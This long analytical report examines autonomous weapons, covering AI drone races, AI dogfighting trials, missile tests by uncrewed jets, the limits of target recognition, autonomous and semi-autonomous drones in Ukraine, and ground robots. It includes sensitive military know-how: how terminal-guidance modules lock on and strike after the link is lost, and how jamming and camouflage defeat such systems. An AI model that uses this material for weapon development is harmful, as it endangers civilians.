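Swift and the Delft drone both carried a map of the gates. The AI Grand Prix, a competition founded by the weapons company Anduril, removed that advantage. Troha (2026), in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*, reports that about 3,000 teams competed in its virtual rounds. Fifteen advanced to a semi-final with real drones in California in September 2026, where nobody knew the gates' exact positions beforehand.

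Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a report for the Czech news site Lupa.cz, writes that the Czech team Remānguys had its drone find one gate, fly carefully through it and only then look for the next. The team's chief executive compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner going round a flat. A team from Kazakhstan chose speed instead, and its drone crashed into the first gate. Remānguys came ninth and qualified for the final, with two of its four drones still working.

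Some of this caution was tactical, because a team that lost all four drones was eliminated. The leading teams may also have flown much faster. But the other conditions were easy, as the organisers of the AI Grand Prix had promised an indoor course with consistent lighting, though with obstacles and visual distractions.

The races suggest that a machine can match or beat an expert on a familiar course, and that much of its speed depends on that familiarity. This is encouraging for terminal guidance, because the last seconds of an attack on a marked truck are a short flight through open air towards one object. A truck can move, however, and is harder to recognise than a square gate of known size. Searching a wood for a hidden truck is closer to the Californian semi-final, with worse light and no guarantee that a truck is there. Under race rules, Kim could wait for the drone to make a mistake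 but could not interfere with it, whereas an enemy could dazzle its camera or hang a net across its path.

### Air combat, and who decides to fire

Software first beat a skilled human at air combat in a simulator. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with five simulated duels between a program from a small company, Heron Systems, and an experienced F-16 pilot. The program won all five. The duels were at close range with guns only, and the program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from its sensors. The program also made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid pilots to practise in real aircraft.

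DARPA and the US Air Force then used a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California, coming within about 600 metres of it. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could take over, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. Officials did not say which side won, so the flights are better evidence of the software's safety than of its ability to outfight a pilot.

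Many modern air battles begin when the aircraft are too far apart for the pilots to see each other. The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing tested software for this kind of fighting in May and June 2025, giving Helsing's program, Centaur, control of a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Helsing (2025) says that it trained Centaur by reinforcement learning and that the program can gain decades of simulated experience in 24 hours. Felstead (2025) reports that the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred and signalled when to fire, but the Gripen E's pilot kept the decision to shoot and could take back control.

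Saab (2025) reports that this first series had three flights, in which the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle and sometimes cut off the data that command centres normally supply. These variations make the test more informative than a single rehearsed encounter. But neither company states in its announcement how often Centaur would have won, and Helsing's claim of "human-level capabilities" is the maker's own assessment. The opposing pilot was also part of the test and had no reason to disrupt it by doing something unexpected.

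In July 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. It was the first of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, to fire a missile. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that the missile was inert and the target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data.

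According to Anduril's account, quoted in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile* (2026), the YFQ-44A took off, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired. The shot tested whether the aircraft could carry out a command and release a missile safely, not whether it could find or identify an enemy. Because the target was digital, we can't tell from the test whether the missile would have hit a real aircraft.

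A second type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired its first missile in November, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes that the missile came from an internal bay, which helps a stealthy aircraft stay hard to detect on radar. He also mentions similar firings by Australia and Turkey. Turkey's Kızılelma drone shot down a real flying target, which is stronger evidence about the missile and radar than either American test.

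| Test | Opponent or target | What the software did | What a human decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | F-16 pilot in a simulator | Flew and fired a simulated gun | Nothing during the duel |
| X-62A, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Flew close-range manoeuvres | Whether to take back control |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Manoeuvred and signalled when to fire | Whether to shoot or take back control |
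| YFQ-44A, 2026 | Digital target | Carried out the firing sequence | Whether to engage |

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". In the same release, General Dale White says that it can execute the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the aircraft is semi-autonomous and the pilot picks each target. If the pilot instead set an area of sky and allowed the aircraft to attack any hostile aircraft in it, the aircraft would be autonomous. It could release the missile with the same equipment, but it would have to identify targets by itself, which neither American firing tested.

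### Recognition when the scene changes

Machines in the races and trials faced gates of a known shape or targets that someone had already picked out. A weapon that searches on its own has to recognise its target, and the published results on recognition are much less impressive.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021, Defense One) describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it to find a single missile seen at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence scores implied about 90 percent. Letting a weapon fire only when its software reports high confidence is not an effective safeguard if the confidence scores stay high when accuracy collapses.

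Weather can have a similar effect. *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024), published by Bloomberg, reports on Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's score fell to around 30 percent. Maven is therefore useful for helping an analyst search thousands of images, but it would be a poor replacement for the analyst.

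In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues tested bad conditions more systematically by adding artificial snow, fog, blur and other damage to ordinary photographs. Standard detectors kept only 30 to 60 percent of their original performance. Training them on pictures with altered textures recovered a substantial part of the loss. Artificial fog is only a rough stand-in for real fog or battlefield smoke, but the result suggests that engineers can prepare a recogniser for conditions they expect. These three results are between two and seven years old, and current software probably does better, but armed forces seldom publish figures that would show how much.

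Camouflage is harder to prepare for because the person wearing it can choose something the engineers have not thought of. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) describes how US Marines fooled a DARPA system that used a camera to detect people. For six days the engineers trained it on Marines walking around. On the seventh they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised in branches from a fir tree.

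The software had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of these Marines looked like one. A human guard would have noticed the box at once, because boxes do not normally move. This is an anecdote about one old system, and a newer model that combines images with language might well describe the image as a box with feet. But such a model may be too slow on a small drone to be useful.

The software only had to detect people, not judge whether they were valid targets. After the test, the engineers could have added boxes and walking trees to the training images, and the same tricks would probably have stopped working, but the next group could have tried new ones, such as hiding under blankets or behind a wheelbarrow. A recogniser that raised the alarm at anything large enough to hide a person would be harder to fool, but most of its alarms would be false.

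## The combat record of autonomous drones

In Ukraine, both sides put targeting software on small attack drones mainly to get around jamming. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone relies on radio to send it commands and receive its video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

A jammer has an advantage over a drone's pilot because an attacking drone flies away from the pilot and towards the jammer. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. When the drone is 5 kilometres from the pilot and 250 metres from the jammer, the jammer is 20 times closer, so at equal transmitting power its signal arrives 400 times stronger. Antennas and terrain change the figure, but a small jammer on a tank can easily drown out the signal from a pilot several kilometres away.

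Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, says that Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Larger, generator-powered jammers reach much further. Ukrainian pilots also lose drones to their own side's jamming, and a hill or building can block the signal between pilot and drone. Software that can finish an attack without the pilot reduces all of these problems.

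Guiding a drone through a fibre-optic cable is another way to overcome jamming, and it does not require autonomy. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries commands and video as light that a radio jammer cannot affect. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use these cables, and that the cables also let them attack behind hills. Magyar Nemzet's *Ukrajna elveszítette a háborút az orosz drónokkal szemben* (2025), a Hungarian summary of a report in The Times, gives a range of 20 kilometres for the cable-guided version of Russia's Molniya drone.

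A drone guided by fibre-optic cable has to carry the spool, the fibre can snag or break, and a refinery 1,000 kilometres away is out of reach. Each drone also needs its own pilot. But the pilot stays connected until the end of the flight and can turn the drone away from an ambulance, which current software can't reliably do. Cable may therefore be enough for an army that only wants to defeat jamming at short range, so jamming alone doesn't make full autonomy inevitable. The case for software is stronger where pilots are scarce or the target is far away.

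### From a marked target to an impact

Terminal guidance is the form of autonomy with the longest record in this war. Manufacturers told CSIS that one of the most widely used systems is the VGI-9. An attack with it goes like this:

1. Before the flight, the crew enters a PIN code. Without the code, an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area, watching live video with an enlarged view in one corner. Readings on the screen show how strong the signal is compared with the noise, and so warn of jamming.
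3. If jamming begins before the pilot has found a target, the pilot switches on a cruise mode. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area and the pilot can steer again.
4. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks the system on to it.
5. The software takes over the steering and starts the final approach. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance towards thinner armour.
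6. If the link fails, the drone carries on and hits the target anyway.

A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, consists of a camera and a small computer board. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The computer only has to track one patch of the image and steer towards it, so it doesn't need a general understanding of the scene.

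In Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link and then struck what was probably a Russian tank. The attack was semi-autonomous because the operator had already selected the target. Descriptions of such strikes are often confusing about this distinction, and even the CSIS study uses "fully autonomous strike" for a VGI-9 attack in which the pilot chose the target and then stopped intervening.

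The ZIR, a module about the size of a bar of soap, goes further and finds targets by itself. According to its maker, it recognises soldiers, tanks, artillery, trucks and civilian cars, locks on from 1 kilometre away and hits within about 90 centimetres. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate. The company also describes loading a drone with a mission to find and attack targets in a set zone without radio contact. Like the Altius, a drone with this module could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether a pilot has to confirm each target.

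### How much the software helps

The most quoted estimate on this subject is that AI assistance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It comes from Bondar's CSIS study of March 2025. Several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies told her the figures were correct, but she did not derive them from a trial or a log of missions. The interviewees knew the subject well, though some of the companies sell guidance systems. Steckler repeats the estimate but adds no evidence for it.

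It is also hard to reconcile with other figures. Bondar writes that the software makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but an increase from 15 to 75 percent, the midpoints of the two ranges, is fivefold. Frontline operators separately told her that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically have a 10 to 15 percent success rate, but that highly skilled pilots achieve 30 to 50 percent. The benefit of a module must therefore depend heavily on the pilot's skill.

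It is also unclear whether the 75 percent figure covers all drones launched. Terminal guidance can help only once the drone is close enough for the pilot to mark a target, so if 75 percent of all launched drones succeed, at least 75 percent must get that close. If drones without the software get that close equally often but only 15 percent of them succeed, at least four in five of those that come within sight of a target must fail in the last stretch. This is plausible against tanks with their own jammers, but less plausible for missions in general, since drones also break down, fly into bad weather, lose their link early or find nothing to attack. The cruise mode would save some of these but not all. Perhaps the interviewees meant only drones that had already locked on, in which case the figure for all launches would be lower.

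Even if the estimate is right, a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it. Operators expect the software to hit within what they call a "reasonable" radius. It will probably hit the tank or trench, but it may miss the weak spot that a good pilot would aim for. A tank may therefore be disabled rather than destroyed.

The estimate allows a rough cost calculation. If a share *q* of drones arrive and each drone costs *c*, a crew needs 1/*q* drones on average for one arrival, which costs *c*/*q*. The table assumes a $500 drone and uses Steckler's figure of $300 for The Fourth Law's module.

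| Drone | Share arriving | Drones per arrival | Price of each | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 10% | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| No module | 20% | 5 | $500 | $2,500 |
| No module, highly skilled pilot | 50% | 2 | $500 | $1,000 |
| With module | 70% | 1.4 | $800 | about $1,140 |
| With module | 80% | 1.25 | $800 | $1,000 |

For an ordinary pilot, the module cuts the cost of getting a drone to its target by a factor of two to five. The interviewees' rule of thumb is about the same, with crews using one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The Fourth Law's founder told CSIS that the module costs only $50 to $100. At $100, the cost of getting a drone to its target falls to between $750 and $860.

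A $300 module pays for itself only if it raises a pilot's arrival rate by at least 60 percent, which is easy for a pilot who starts at 15 percent but impossible for the best pilots, who already reach 70 percent. Most of the saving therefore comes from making mediocre pilots good, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such features in half an hour to a day. For ordinary pilots, the module can be worthwhile even if it makes hits less precise. On the least favourable figures in the table, $2,500 without the module and $1,140 with it, it stops being worthwhile only if an assisted arrival is less than about half as likely as an unassisted one to put the target out of action. The calculation leaves out the crew's pay and the danger to the crew, both of which would favour the module, since fewer launches mean less time within reach of the enemy.

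The combat record is good evidence that semi-autonomous drones are feasible now. They have worked, they are cheap, and manufacturers produce them in series. The record is much weaker evidence about drones that choose their own targets, because in every semi-autonomous attack a person has already recognised and judged the target.

### The cases nearest to full autonomy

Proving that a weapon chose its own target is harder than proving that it hit something. Strike videos seldom show how the target was chosen, and a drone without a radio link may be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Better evidence would be the weapon's software, or repeated behaviour that neither a pilot nor a fixed route could explain.

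The earliest possible case of an autonomous drone attack is a 2020 incident in Libya. According to Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, a United Nations report raised the possibility that a drone had directed itself to attack militia fighters, but it is difficult to prove that no human was involved. A drone may well be able to attack without a link to an operator, but that doesn't show that this one did, so the incident is weak evidence of autonomous use.

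The reported attack near Bakhmut is no better as evidence of autonomy. Around 2024, Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers there with quadcopters described as fully autonomous, but other reports indicate that crews had preprogrammed them. If a crew marks a trench on a map and the quadcopter bombs it, the crew has chosen the target. The quadcopter would be autonomous only if its crew had given it an area and left it to find the soldiers.

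Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had carried out strikes in Crimea with a drone that chooses its targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. McAuliffe notes that Fedorov gave no date and said Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone. Fedorov was in a position to know, and his acknowledgement that the drone is not mass-produced makes his claim more credible, but officials at war have good reasons to advertise a new weapon. The claim also seems to conflict with Ukrainian defence ministry rules, which require a human to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Without wreckage or a flight record, outsiders cannot tell how wide a choice of targets the drone had.

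Russia's V2U is the best-documented case, because analysts have taken crashed ones apart. It is a catapult-launched, propeller-driven loitering munition about 1.2 metres across. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, it can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead that can wreck a vehicle. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the drone on 9 June 2025, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions signs that Russia had been using it since February.

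Wrecked V2U drones contain a small Nvidia computer that can run recognition software. McAuliffe reports that examples from late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control. If that equipment was missing before the crash, rather than burned or broken off, nobody was steering those drones in their last minutes. Earlier examples still had it, so an operator could have been steering them. But even a drone with a computer and no radio could be flying to a fixed location its crew had chosen, so the parts alone don't establish that it selects targets.

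In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) concludes from the drones' behaviour, including independent target selection and flight in jammed areas, that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. She had previously been sceptical, writing in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Her caution is still appropriate because most of the evidence reaches the public through Ukraine, a party to the war, and the observed behaviour has more than one possible explanation. She also reports that Russia kept using the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused, so its use in combat does not show that it selects targets well.

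The July 2026 strike on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. In McAuliffe's account, Russian operators selected the station as the target area and software on the drone picked the final aim point. Humans therefore decided to attack the station, but whether the weapon was autonomous depends on how much the software could choose. If the operators wanted to hit the station and the software only decided which part of it to strike, the weapon was semi-autonomous. If they let it attack any vehicle or person it recognised there, it was autonomous.

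| Case | What humans reportedly did | Type of evidence | Evidence that software chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Unclear | UN report | Weak |
| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | May have preprogrammed the attack | Press reports that conflict | Weak |
| Crimea, date unknown | Launched the drone | Official claim | Weak to moderate |
| V2U, from 2025 | Launched the drone | Wreckage and observed behaviour | Fairly strong for later examples |
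| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Selected the petrol station | Second-hand account | Moderate for the aim point, weak for the target |

Manufacturers' claims deserve particular suspicion. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet, says the drone has hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, and its publicity implies that AI guides the final dive. Ukrainian technical specialists whom Bondar asked doubted this, because the flight path in the strike video looked to them more like a human pilot making corrections. A more modest version of the claim has some support. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" during the final approach, and that it then does the job for him. He would already have chosen the target by then.

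### Recognition errors in combat

In December 2026, Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, wrote that Russia had put AI targeting software into Molniya drones attacking Zaporizhzhia and into the larger Geran drones attacking Kyiv. Obozrevatel's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* quotes him as warning that the system often produces many false positives and that nobody should ever use it without a human, because of the danger to civilians. He said some of the drones operate fully autonomously, while others combine automatic and remote control. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) repeats Lee's assessment via the BBC, so the two articles count as one source.

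Lee gave no error rate, but one should expect many false positives in a city. If one vehicle in a thousand is military, about 91 percent of the alarms from the recogniser in the earlier example will be false. To reduce that share to 1 percent, the software would have to raise false alarms about a thousand times less often. Armies can avoid much of the problem by looking for large fixed objects such as power stations, or by launching only where there are few civilians. Russia has not taken this approach, and Lee describes it as increasingly willing to take risks with its long-range strikes.

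Ukrainian officials broadly agree that the software is in use but disagree about how much it does. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said that Russia had fitted the jet-powered Geran-4 with machine vision to recognise and follow certain targets. He added that the extent of Russia's use of AI is hard to judge, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Drone Swarm?* reports an earlier disagreement about Shahed drones, the Iranian design on which the Geran is based. Ukraine's ambassador to the European Union said that they could recognise a power station without a connection, but an unnamed Ukrainian military official considered the technology more conventional than it seemed.

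McAuliffe writes that on some Gerans a human selects the target and a seeker guides only the last part of the flight. That would make them semi-autonomous, like an FPV drone with a module but with a much larger warhead. A jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region in late September 2026 and killed two railway workers, but it is impossible to tell from the hit alone whether a person or a program found the locomotive.

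Shooting down drones is an easier and less dangerous job for software, because the sky contains few objects and an interceptor that attacks the wrong one is less likely to kill somebody. Ukraine's air force says that automated gun turrets with computer vision have shot down their first drones, including jet-powered Geran-5s, and a soldier said that about 50 rounds were enough to bring down one Geran. The DroneHunter, an American interceptor used in Ukraine, chases other drones and catches them in a net without a pilot. Undark reports that a human authorises the chase first, and that all the manufacturer's customers have wanted this. Like the Phalanx on a warship, these machines benefit from having few other objects around, though friendly drones make the sky over Ukraine more crowded than the open sea.

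### Whether swarms work

Drones attacking together are a swarm only if they sense or signal to one another and adjust what they do. If one is shot down, for example, another takes over its target. A commander can launch a hundred drones at the same city on preset routes without any such coordination.

Russian industry has promised drone swarms for years. In 2021 the manufacturer Kronshtadt presented the Grom, a large uncrewed aircraft meant to direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Two years later it announced a partnership with another company to write the swarm software, which suggests to Bondar that its own attempt had failed. The Grom was still in development in 2024. Bondar found no evidence that Russia had used such a swarm in combat, and the Ukrainian soldiers she asked could not confirm that it had. Since Russia readily tries unfinished weapons at the front,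 she infers that the idea is still at the concept stage.

The V2U is the main evidence for swarming in combat. Bondar reports that V2Us act in groups and carry visual markings, which apparently let them recognise one another by camera. This would let them coordinate without radio, which can be jammed. How they use the markings is less certain than that they have them. They may only be following the drone in front, which takes far less software than dividing up targets. The Kyiv Post article mentions a radio module on Russian Gerbera drones that lets several of them form a network. Commentators saw it as an early sign of a swarm, but the network could also just relay video or commands.

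The CSIS study found only small Ukrainian experiments with swarming in early 2025. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, who would profit from enthusiasm about autonomous drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". That August, Steckler described the technology as immature, vulnerable to jamming and dependent on at least one pilot. Jamming is a particular problem because drones that coordinate by radio depend again on the kind of link that onboard guidance was supposed to replace.

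Cherevashenko believes that AI may help Russia plan its raids, since waves of drones with short pauses between them would be hard to coordinate by hand. Even if he is right, planning software at a headquarters would not make the drones a swarm. Small groups of drones with simple coordination may already fly in combat, but there is no good evidence of drones that divide targets among themselves and adapt as a group.

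### How many autonomous drones there are

Nobody has published a reliable count for autonomous drones in combat. *Війна безпілотних систем* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that Russia sent 10,946 propeller drones, including decoys, and 9,458 jet drones into Ukrainian airspace in autumn 2026. Ukraine shot down roughly 80 percent of the propeller drones but only 60 to 70 percent of the jets. These figures don't separate drones that chose their own targets from those whose targets were chosen by people, and the jets' speed could explain why a larger share of them got through.

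Purchases give a better idea of scale, at least for the early period. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. Most of these features assisted a pilot. Numbers have probably grown a lot since then. One expert told UNN that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every published Ukrainian long-range drone strike on Russian supply vehicles. But drone units choose which strikes to publish, and an operator may still have approved the target.

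The only usage figure for drones that may need no pilot after launch is an estimate for the V2U. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected the wreckage, put its use in May 2025 at up to 30 to 50 a day. He also thought that Russia was using these flights to train the drone's AI. Even 50 a day for a year would come to about 18,000, or less than 1 percent of the millions of drones that the two sides make annually. McAuliffe likewise concludes that drones with autonomous functions are a small percentage of those deployed, and the vast majority of the rest still have a pilot.

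## The combat record of ground robots

Ukrainian ground robots now do dangerous work that soldiers used to do. Their record is the closest we have to a real test of replacing soldiers with machines, though people still drive almost all of them by remote control.

### What the mission counts include

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The table also includes figures for August from Jauns.lv's *kājnieku vietā kaujā dodas roboti* (2026) and for other months from Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026).

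| 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 7,511 | 7,960 | 9,072 | 11,028 | 14,059 | 16,664 | 19,969 | 25,143 | 31,398 |

The vast majority of ground robot missions are simple supply runs. Attack drones have made the last stretch before the front too dangerous for trucks, and losing a robot costs money but doesn't kill a driver.

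These figures are more reliable than most wartime claims because units log each successful mission in Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield-management software. A separate system verifies the missions and awards points, which units can exchange for equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). The points give units a reason to record every trip, but depending on how the system calculates them, they may also encourage units to split one load across two trips.

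Much of the growth in missions came from units new to ground robots. Bidochko reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. The average unit therefore ran about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, though experienced units may have done more while newcomers started slowly.

The count covers only successes, so nobody can calculate an average failure rate without knowing how many robots set out. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The failure rate must be much lower elsewhere.

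The count of 9,000 missions in March is also a poor measure of fighting. The ministry describes these missions as supply and evacuation, whereas Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes them as the work of robots with weapons or explosives. The ministry's description is far more plausible, since even in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots, Bidochko found that combat made up only 2 percent of the robots' tasks.

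### What the robot does and what people do

| Task | Robot | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Carries the load | Load it, drive it by video and unload it |
| Evacuation | Carries the casualty, sometimes in an armoured capsule | Choose the route, drive, help the casualty aboard |
| Mining and demining | Carries mines or clearing equipment | Choose the area and drive |
| Holding a position | Keeps a camera and gun in place; some models detect and track possible targets | Watch the video, decide when to fire, replace batteries |
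| Assault | Brings a gun, launcher or explosive charge close to the enemy | Find the enemy with aerial drones, attack, then occupy the ground |

Robots have replaced the most human effort in supply. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons by robot in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later, by Bidochko's account. Evacuation is harder because the robot has to come back. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon drove about 12 kilometres each way along a mined route to fetch a wounded soldier. The trip took 12 hours, during which an FPV drone hit the robot and the operator briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Commanders can also keep sending robots over ground where they would not willingly keep sending stretcher teams. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back.

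It is unclear how common such rescues are. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts their share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent. Both figures could be right if the second includes transfers between hospitals far behind the front. The brigade is also well equipped, which makes it a poor guide to the whole army.

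Demining suits a remotely operated machine because the area is known beforehand and the work is repetitive. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes the Zmiy, a robot costing roughly $20,000 that clears 7,000 square metres a day. Ground robots can also carry far more explosive than a small drone. In January 2026, the 3rd Assault Brigade published footage of a robot carrying twelve anti-tank mines in an attack on a building where Russian soldiers were sheltering.

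The most soldier-like job for a ground robot is holding a position. One robot with a machine gun reportedly did so for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute. But the Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about a day before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, so somebody presumably had to service this one repeatedly. A robot can fire at anyone who approaches, but it cannot repair the trench or search the next one.

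Software has begun to do some of the driving. In October 2026, a regiment of Ukraine's Khartiia corps sent a robot on a 20-kilometre supply run near Kharkiv, and software drove 93 percent of the way. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), another system had first scanned the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a 3D model. The robot's cameras recognised the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software chose how to steer. An operator could adjust the route and speed, and took control for 1.4 kilometres. This contradicts UA.News and UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, which both reported that no human intervened, but Militarnyi's account is more detailed.

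This is real progress, though it is only one run. Like Waymo's taxis, the robot relied on a route mapped beforehand. A robot attacking an enemy trench has no such map, and shellfire can change ground that has already been mapped.

### Losses, mud and lost links

A platoon leader told News Anyway (2026) that a robot may survive five to ten missions near the front. A commander in the Khartiia corps said it might last 20 missions in some places but only three or four in his own area. An average of ten missions means losing the robot on about one mission in ten, while an average of three or four means losing it on a quarter to a third of missions. Such rates are tolerable for carrying water but frightening for a passenger. A platoon commander quoted by UNIAN acknowledged that the wounded sometimes refuse the ride, perhaps because of this risk.

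Russian robots are vulnerable too. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026) reports an official count of 4,073 destroyed or disabled by Ukrainian drones between January and late November 2026, all recorded on video and verified by specialists. Yet Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's official total since 2022 is only 3,213. The General Staff may leave out robots that were only disabled.

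Terrain causes many of the other failures. Mud wears out tracks and motors, and Bidochko writes that robots that do well on test ranges often first meet their hardest ground in combat. A model that works in a town may fail in dense woodland, so even apart from its software, the vehicle isn't general-purpose.

Operators also have a poor view of the ground around the robot. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, writes in *Networked for War* that in Afghanistan in 2013 he once spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine. It had four cameras, but none showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he kept stopping to switch between them and piece together the shape of the ground. Losing contact with the robot was his team's most common cause of failure, and when it happened the team leader had to disarm the bomb by hand. In Ukraine, an aerial drone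 can show the operator the ground from above, but that takes another pilot and another link.

Keeping the control link has become harder as distances have grown. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes through the most dangerous zone now extend to 15 or 20. Satellite links reach that far but often carry too little data for good video, and since mid-2026 Russia has been jamming the frequencies that Starlink terminals use. Fibre-optic cable catches on trees and rocks. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukrainian crews therefore fit several control systems to each robot. If they all fail, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road.

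### Attacks without infantry

Ukrainians have claimed at least three "firsts" for attacks using unmanned systems instead of infantry. In December 2024, a spokesman said that the Khartiia Brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with only machine-gun robots and FPV drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024). In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade claimed the first confirmed success. On 13 April 2026, President Zelensky said that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war".

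404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* noted that Zelensky didn't specify which operation he meant. The Deccan Herald article links his claim to an assault in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025, apparently the one the 3rd Assault Brigade had already announced. Experts cited in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) said his statement was mainly a PR move. Two accounts describe the assault itself in some detail.

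*Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) describes an attack on a Russian position that had withstood two earlier attacks by neighbouring units. The brigade sent robots that looked like small garden wagons, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, and one robot drove in and exploded while the others held back. As another robot approached, the Russians held up a piece of cardboard with a message that they wanted to surrender. Two soldiers came out, and drones escorted them to Ukrainian lines. Ukrainian troops then secured the position.

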